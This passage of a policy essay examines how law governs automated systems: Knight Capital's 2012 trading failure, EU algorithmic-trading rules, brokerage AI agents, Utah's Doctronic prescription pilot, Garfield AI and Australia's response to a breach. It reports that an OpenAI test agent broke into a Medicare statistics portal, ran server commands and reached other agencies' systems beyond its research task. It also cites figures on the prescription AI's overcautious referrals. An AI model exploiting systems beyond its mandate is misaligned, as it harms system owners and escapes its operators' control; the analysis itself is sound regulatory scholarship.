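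The firm must supervise the controls, keep a written description of them for examiners, and review them at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC does not approve them before the firm starts trading.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also requires brokerage employees to register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm. FINRA announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21, which its *Market Access Rule* lists. To register, these employees must pass an exam on trading rules. A programmer can learn what the program must not do by studying for the exam, but it does not test the code.

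### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

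In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. It was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the eighth server sent millions of orders and completed about 4 million trades. After 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others.

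From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

### What the law did afterwards, and what the rule should have done before

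In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called it the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can have given the firm little extra reason to be careful. Knight also broke ordinary conduct rules by not marking short sales and not arranging to borrow the shares. Those breaches were side effects of the fault, and punishing them would not have prevented it.

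Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some traders got worse prices and others better ones, and the penalty went to the US Treasury. A trader who lost a few hundred dollars this way would have had little reason to sue.

The market access rule already required controls that could have stopped the losses early:

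| Control | What Knight had | What it could have done on August 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for duplicate and mistaken orders just before they reach the market | Checks earlier in the process, but none comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it | Stopped the router once it had filled the customers' orders |
| Automatic stop at a firm-wide capital limit | A monitoring screen that staff had to watch, with no automatic alerts | Stopped all trading at the limit |
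| Safeguards for releasing software | No written procedure for SMARS | Found the missed server before the market opened |
| Instructions for emergencies | None | Told staff when to disconnect the router |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to the router. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even a firm-wide limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million if losses grew in proportion to the position. A capital limit also helps with the problem Shavell identified, that some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause, because it caps exposure at an amount the firm can cover.

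The rule had been fully in force for eight months, but Knight hadn't complied with it. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm had fixed only that specific problem. In his 2012 certificate, the chief executive stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting error he hadn't noticed.

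Licensing the program would probably not have helped, because the fault came from how Knight installed it. An examiner testing the new code would have seen it work, as it did on seven servers. A check on the orders leaving the firm did not require anyone to predict the installation mistake.

### Europe's duty to test and notify

The European Union regulates the same activity through MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, which has applied since 2018. The law defines algorithmic trading broadly, as any trading in which a program determines some aspect of an order beyond routing it to an exchange (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026).

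Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to have limits and checks against mistaken orders, as the American rule does, and to test and monitor their systems fully. They must also notify their national regulator, and the regulator of each market where they trade, that they use algorithms. Regulators can then demand a description of the strategies, limits and tests. Firms do not need approval for each program, but regulators know whom to question before anything goes wrong. In the United States, the SEC learned about the gaps in Knight's controls only after the firm's trading failure.

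More detailed rules, known as RTS 6, require a designated person to authorise each new system and each substantial update. Firms must set limits on a new algorithm's orders and positions before using it, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This kill switch would probably have helped Knight more than additional testing. But firms assess their own compliance each year, so a European firm could make Knight's mistake of reviewing only the controls it already had.

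On February 26, 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) addressed AI in a supervisory briefing for national regulators, whose practices had diverged on testing, governance and outsourcing (ESMA 2026). Linklaters' *MiFID II* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI, and that a trading system may also have to meet the EU's AI Act. Under the briefing, regulators should look at AI in firms' yearly self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. That could be difficult with a large language model, because its developers often can't explain a particular output. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), by the law firm CMS, says the briefing isn't binding but advises treating it as a clear guide to what supervisors expect.

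### AI agents inside brokerage firms

American regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use and that the SEC will not dictate which models they choose.

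FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, likewise notes that its supervision rule applies to AI as it does to other tools. It suggests that firms consider how to record an agent's actions, where a human should approve them, and how to restrict what the agent can do. In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's head of regulatory operations, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that firms were beginning to explore several types of agents, including ones that devise strategies and execute trades. The article created no new requirements.

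FINRA's next report, published on December 7, 2026, was more specific. A quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA suggested that firms keep agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, log their activity in detail, and establish clear authority to shut them down. These suggestions are not binding, but they are more cautious than the market access rule, which lets any program trade if the broker controls its orders.

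### Agents that belong to the customer

On May 27, 2026, the retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, though Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total.

According to Robinhood (2026), the agent trades in a separate account and can spend only what the customer deposits there. The customer receives a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent by pressing a button. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, notes that the agent can nonetheless view positions, balances and order history across all the customer's accounts.

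The separate account is probably the strongest of these protections, because it works like an automatic capital limit. The notifications, like Knight's monitoring screen, depend on a person noticing the problem in time, and Robinhood warns that agent trading may be hard to stop in real time. The service began with shares only, but Robinhood planned to add options and futures. Some of those contracts can lose more than the money put up for them, so a cap on deposits may not be enough.

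Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trades and state that the company does not supervise or audit the agents. The market access rule still applies, so whichever broker sends the orders to an exchange must apply the rule's limits. But those limits would not stop an agent from putting a retiree's savings into a single speculative stock if each order was of normal size and the account could pay for it.

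Whether the agent or its developer needs to register is unsettled. An adult can trade on her own account without a licence, and Robinhood treats the agent as her tool. But registered advisers that send trades to customers' accounts already have to follow investor protection rules. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) warned investors that unregistered services might not put the client's interests first. An AI company whose agent picks the shares may be doing much the same thing as those services.

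A sensible dividing line would be who makes the investment decision. If the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a fund whenever its price falls by 5%, the agent is carrying out her strategy. If she just tells it to make her money, the investment choices come from the developer's model, and the case for treating the developer as an adviser is much stronger. This line would be hard to apply when one agent does both.

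In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress asked the SEC when an agent or its developer would have to register, what liability developers bear, and whether a customer's use of an agent reduces the broker's duties. They requested answers by July 31, but no reply appears to be public. At the start of December, none of the 2026 regulatory notices listed in FINRA's *Notices* had a title about AI agents.

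The letter also raised herding, in which many agents with similar training sell at the same time. A broker's controls would miss this if every order was within limits.

Another weakness of conduct rules here is that several of the most important ones depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. LexBlog points out that if an autonomous agent places and withdraws such orders by its own logic, it is unclear who had that intent. Traffic law mostly avoids this problem, since running a red light is an offence whatever the driver meant to do. The market access rule also avoids it, since the SEC had to prove only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anybody there wanted to flood the market.

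### Trading without a broker

This model works because three things are already in place. Orders have to pass through a broker that regulators know and can punish. The broker can trace each order to an account, and Robinhood's separate accounts also show which orders came from an agent. The broker can stop the orders even if the program keeps sending them, because it controls the connection to the market.

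The main objection is that many activities, including some kinds of trading, have no such gateway. Someone who keeps crypto assets in a wallet on her own computer can trade through software on a blockchain without a broker. Atkins described blockchain programs that execute a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction within seconds. An agent with access to such a wallet can keep trading until the money runs out or its owner intervenes. The blockchain records every transaction, but under an address that may not identify anyone.

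McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* (2026) describes an April statement that lets some providers of crypto trading interfaces operate without registering as broker-dealers. The statement does not cover providers that execute or route orders, exercise discretion over trades, or hold customers' assets. This seems fair to a company that only supplies an interface, but it may leave nobody in the chain with a duty to check the orders.

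Outside finance, a gateway often covers only some of what an agent does. Robinhood's credit card for agents lets the customer set a spending limit, and a card issuer could enforce such limits on purchases much as a broker does on trades. But an agent can also send emails, post messages and run code through dozens of companies, none of which sees everything it does. Proposals to give agents verifiable identities would make their actions easier to trace, but someone would still need the power and duty to stop them.

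## AI that prescribes drugs and AI that practises law

Trading programs need no licence because the brokerage firm holds one. In medicine and law, most licences belong to individual people, and rules against unauthorised practice make it illegal for anyone else to do certain work. Software that renews prescriptions or runs a court claim would normally break those rules. Utah promised not to enforce its rules against one company, Doctronic, for one task. In England, the regulator of solicitors licensed Garfield AI as a law firm, whose human lawyers are accountable for its software.

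### Software and unauthorised practice

Legislators wrote these rules for people, and courts have struggled to apply them to programs. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, which helped people fill in wills and other legal forms, was practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it does not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban on the program. The exemption let people keep using a cheap and useful product, but it also let companies avoid the rules by adding a disclaimer.

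Regulators can apply conduct rules to the same kind of product without deciding whether software can practise law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission's final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. This approach penalises false advertising but does little for a customer who has already been harmed, for example because the software missed a deadline.

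### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules temporarily so that companies could test AI. The agency that regulates the field must also agree. An agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office can end it at any time for any reason, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce the rules on unlicensed practice while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions on the agreed terms. The agreement is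 in substance a licence for a single task, because the task was illegal without the state's permission and the state can limit or withdraw that permission. The office, however, says such agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. The AI asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

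The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances and injections. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

### What 250 cases can show

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

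These numbers are large enough to expose common errors but not rare ones. If each patient has one renewal and errors are independent, the chance of a given error appearing at least once is:

| How often the error occurs | In the first 250 cases | In the first 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 12% |

Doctors also have to recognise an error, and 250 cases spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug. They can learn almost nothing about how the AI handles a blood thinner from checking blood pressure renewals. The office has since tightened the test, and each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before moving to the second phase. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250.

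### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner. But the Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or other health care providers. The doctor's name therefore protects patients less than it seems to, although they can still sue.

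In its terms of service, Doctronic declared that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which made suing look difficult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The pilot had been running for four months by then, which suggests that nobody had dealt with the terms before launch.

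The agreement signed in October 2025 required adequate "financial resources" but did not mention insurance. The office now requires companies to carry malpractice cover for AI errors or insure themselves. Self-insurance is the weaker option for a small company because it offers no protection against Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because few people had sued.

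Doctronic must also report to the office every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or injuries it knows of.

### The results so far

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were still approving every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the others. A second doctor reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious.

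Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the AI would have approved about 720, and about 22 of those would have satisfied neither doctor. In the third phase, reviewers would see only one or two of the 22. These approvals would not necessarily cause injuries, because a doctor who wants a recent blood test may find that it is normal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic analysed the early disagreements for the office and rated the worst "minor-to-moderate" risk. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

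The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also only a proxy for safety, because two doctors and an AI can all approve a renewal without knowing that the patient's kidneys are failing. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use without a doctor.

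Doctronic's best-known figure is even weaker evidence. The company says its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, but that figure measures how often treatment plans aligned in its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of those cases. The study did not test prescription renewals.

The state has little evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Its memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but that share includes people who cannot afford the drugs, and quicker renewals would not help them.

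### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20 it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions. Officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond having a doctor approve every renewal.

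Much of the dispute is about which patient records the AI can access. Surescripts records which drugs a patient has collected, while a full medical record would also contain test results and doctor's notes. The office conceded that full records matter most for long-term illness. But it also found that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists there can already issue emergency refills without a full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or see a doctor by video, without requiring either.

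Doctors also have a financial interest in keeping renewals to themselves, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict, but some of their objections were sound. Several clinicians had vetted the drug list before launch and left flecainide on it, and the state removed the drug only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticised the list in public. The office described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring laboratory results for three blood-thinning drugs and a diuretic. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals, though its role is advisory.

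### The federal regulator

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, which requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the board's call for suspension, notes that it is unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman. A doctor who approves each renewal probably satisfies the requirement, but it is harder to argue that a doctor who sees one renewal in ten has prescribed the other nine.

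The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also treat the software as a medical device that needs its approval. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. As a result, the pilot depends on a policy that a new FDA commissioner could reverse, and nobody at federal level has assessed the software for this use.

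### From renewals to new prescriptions

Mello warned about "scope creep", in which a narrow approval leads to much wider use, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah has since approved two more companies to renew prescriptions. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). One of them, Nolla Health, may diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels for it.

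Nolla faces a stricter test than Doctronic did. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. According to Doctronic's published figures, its AI would fail a 95% test if the state counted only the first doctor's opinion, but pass if either doctor's approval was enough. A benchmark like this therefore needs a precise definition of agreement before anyone sees the results.

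The first term of Doctronic's agreement ended in October 2026. The office still lists the company among its pilots and says any continuation requires a new decision, but it does not appear to have published one.

### Garfield AI

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield AI, which it described as the first law firm to provide services through AI. Philip Young, a former City of London litigator, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a physicist, to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000.

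Disputes of that size usually go to the small claims track of the county court, where the winner cannot normally recover a lawyer's fees. Paying a solicitor to chase a £900 invoice therefore rarely makes sense, and many businesses write off the debt. At launch, Garfield charged £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter threatening legal action. Its software can also prepare the claim and guide the client through the court process up to trial.

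Running a court case is a reserved activity in England, and doing it without authorisation is a crime. Garfield is an authorised firm, so it needed no waiver and must follow the ordinary rules for law firms. Before approving Garfield, the regulator, the SRA, asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. The SRA did not announce any test of the software itself, so it licensed the firm without certifying what the system can do.

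The software is not allowed to suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent precedents, and it cannot take a step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The firm must carry professional insurance, which for a company must cover at least £3 million per claim. If the firm breaks the rules, the SRA can fine it, restrict it or shut it down, and a tribunal can bar a solicitor from practising.

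Client approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A plumber can confirm that a customer owes him £900, but he probably can't tell whether the claim form calculates the interest correctly or names the right company. His approval also doesn't protect the defendant. If a defendant ignores a claim for a fixed sum, the court can enter judgment without a judge considering whether the debt is real, and an unpaid judgment can damage the defendant's credit record for six years. A mistaken claim against somebody who has moved house could succeed without anyone contesting it.

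The solicitors are the main protection against that. Young said at launch that he was checking every output and expected to move to sampling later, much as Utah plans to do with Doctronic. Unlike in Utah, the person choosing the sample in England risks his own licence.

### A licence for a task or for a firm

| | Doctronic in Utah | Garfield in England |
|---|---|---|
| What the permission covers | Renewing listed drugs | Practising as a law firm |
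| How long it lasts | 12 months, with possible extensions | No fixed end |
| Who answers to the professional regulator | The company; the state waived discipline for doctors who only lend their names | The firm and its named solicitors |
| Who decides how much humans check | The state | The firm |
| Adding a new kind of work | Needs a new or amended agreement | Mostly the firm's decision, under SRA rules |
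| Public data on performance | Some | None required |

Utah's approach gives the regulator finer control. It could remove flecainide without touching the other drugs, and it knows how often doctors disagree with the AI. But officials have to work out the terms for every task, and in a presentation, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* programme asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals. England's approach scales more easily because the firm writes its own controls, as a broker does under the market access rule. But it depends on the solicitors having enough time to supervise. One solicitor can reasonably answer for 50 letters a week, but if the firm sends 50,000, he cannot see most of the process he is answering for.

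The two approaches could be combined. Utah could keep its drug lists and phases but stop waiving discipline for the named doctors, which would give them a reason to question the software. Some doctors might refuse to be named on those terms, but the state would then learn something about how far they trust the system.

### Licensing the AI itself

A more ambitious idea is to license the AI as a practitioner. In November 2025, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine) that the FDA's medical device rules suit software with one fixed function, whereas clinical AI can do many jobs and keeps changing. They proposed borrowing from the licensing of clinicians, who must prove their competence, train under supervision, stay within a defined scope of practice and accept continuing oversight.

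A bill in Congress would allow something similar for prescribing. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, after an earlier version in 2023. The bill would let an AI system count as a practitioner under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. That would settle the legal question about Utah's pilot and require the federal review that the pilot lacks. But the bill doesn't define a standard of competence for prescribing, so the states and the FDA would have to set one.

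An examination, though the obvious choice, would have the same weakness as a road test for software. A medical exam covers only a fraction of what a doctor needs to know, and it works partly because the candidate has also spent years treating patients under supervision.

Software can pass an exam without having the ability the exam is supposed to indicate. In a 2025 study at Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave language models written medical scenarios, and the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When members of the public consulted the same models about the same scenarios, they identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine. This was partly because people left out important details and the models did not ask for them. Newer models may do better, but the study shows why a regulator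 should test the whole exchange with a patient.

An AI's errors also spread differently from doctors' errors. Suppose 5% of doctors wrongly believe that two drugs are safe together. About 5% of the patients who take both are at risk, and a colleague or pharmacist who knows better may catch the mistake. If an AI has a 5% chance of learning the same false belief, the average risk is the same, but either all of its patients who take both drugs are at risk or none are. If all are, doctors in the third phase would look at no more than one in ten of those patients' cases.

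Using copies of the same AI also makes errors easier to find and correct. If the AI makes an error in one renewal out of 1,000 and handles 100,000 a month, it will make about 100 such errors, and a 10% sample should contain around ten with the same cause. That pattern is much easier to spot than ten unrelated errors by ten doctors. Once the company finds the cause, a single update can correct every copy, whereas retraining doctors takes years. Until doctors have reviewed a large number of cases, a limit on patient numbers would serve the same purpose as Nevada's caps on robotaxi fleets.

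A doctor fears losing a licence that took her a decade to earn, but software has no career to protect, so the deterrent has to fall on the company or its staff. Suspending an AI's licence would also cut off all its patients at once. If 50,000 people relied on it for heart medicine, a regulator might hesitate to suspend it, because missed doses could do more harm than the fault. The licence would need to include a plan for moving patients to human doctors quickly.

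Supervised training after medical school is a better model than the exam. Utah's presentation lists a "digital residency" monitored by the state as one possible long-term system, alongside training that the FDA would evaluate. Doctronic's phases already resemble a residency, since doctors watch the AI do the actual job and give it more independence as it proves reliable. A human resident who has treated hundreds of patients well can be trusted with many conditions she has rarely seen, but an AI's independence should extend only to the kinds of cases that doctors have checked. Utah's rule of 250 prescriptions per group of medicines is a step in that direction. Doctors would also have to retest the AI after major updates, as with driving software. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

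## General-purpose agents under existing law

Prescribing drugs and running court claims require a licence, whoever does them. Most of what a general-purpose agent does, such as browsing websites, filling in forms and running code, requires none, so its operator only has to obey ordinary law. That law is fairly easy to apply when a case depends on what happened or how careful a company was, but much harder when a breach requires intent, as Australia found in 2026.

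### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research Australian spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company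 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access.

Stone (2026) pointed out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records. But other sites were also involved. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI eventually named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

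| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
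| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government lost a day and a half as a result, and the news took another week to reach the Prime Minister's office. Most of the delay came before the email, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. It began that review after its agents attacked several other platforms during tests in July.

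The released documents show that the government learned of the breach from OpenAI. This is an extreme case of the problem Shavell identified, that firms take less care when they expect not to be sued. A five-day reporting deadline, like the one for serious crashes of driverless cars in the United States, would have brought the email forward by about 24 days. But it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To do that, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run.

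### Nobody meant to break in

A person who deliberately did what the agent did would have committed a crime. The most relevant Australian offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, but OpenAI says its models took "actions we did not intend".

The lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for offences of this kind in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Software has no legal personality, so it can't have intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A prosecutor would have to show that the person or company that deployed the agent had the intent, which Hattie thought would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator did not direct or foresee.

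Under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can also prove a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to create a culture that required compliance. But the code also requires that someone did the forbidden act on the company's behalf, and its term "agent" refers to a human. Prosecutors could argue that the employees who started the test caused the break-in. They would then need evidence that OpenAI tolerated hacking, not just that it was careless.

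Distance was not the obstacle, because the code covers conduct abroad that has results in Australia.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute anyway. He said OpenAI could have prevented the hacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, since developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Both are strong arguments that OpenAI should have seen the risk, but carelessness is not enough for a conviction under the existing offence.

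Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. When reporters asked Albanese whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

A civil negligence claim would not require proof of intent. The government could ask for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the server. But courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Albanese described the direct effects as minor, so a lawsuit might cost more than it recovered.

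### Australia's response

Before the breach, the Australian Government's stated policy was to rely on existing law. Its *Keep Australians safe* describes established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, with each regulator responsible for its own field. In July, two months before he learned of the breach, Albanese announced an end to the case-by-case approach and promised an AI office in his own department, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). The breach probably strengthened this change of policy.

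On November 10 the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027.

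None of the duties announced so far would require a company to get approval before it releases or tests a model. Australia is therefore proposing new AI-specific conduct rules, enforced by a specialised regulator, rather than a licence.

The recommendation most relevant to intent is a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it was responsible for developing did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia created a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. If an employee or contractor bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty, even if no director knew, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

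The burden of proof may differ between the two offences. A company accused of failing to prevent bribery must show that its procedures were adequate. The review's wording for AI makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, which suggests that prosecutors would have to prove it, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. The wording also covers only developers. A business that took someone else's model, removed its safeguards and deployed it on the web might escape liability, depending on how Parliament defines developing a model.

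Walsh doubts that fines can deter these companies, saying it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". That is true of fixed fines, but less so of fines that rise with turnover. The low chance of detection is probably a bigger problem.

Heavy penalties could also make detection worse, because a company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has less reason to look for them. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tried to balance punishment and detection in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found the speed and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also recommended exploring legal protections for companies that report promptly, modelled on existing limits on how Australian officials may use what firms tell them about cyberattacks.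 One way to reconcile these aims would be to penalise companies less for incidents they report and much more for those they hide.

The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know they were capable.

### America's consumer protection agency

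The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which predates AI by decades. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

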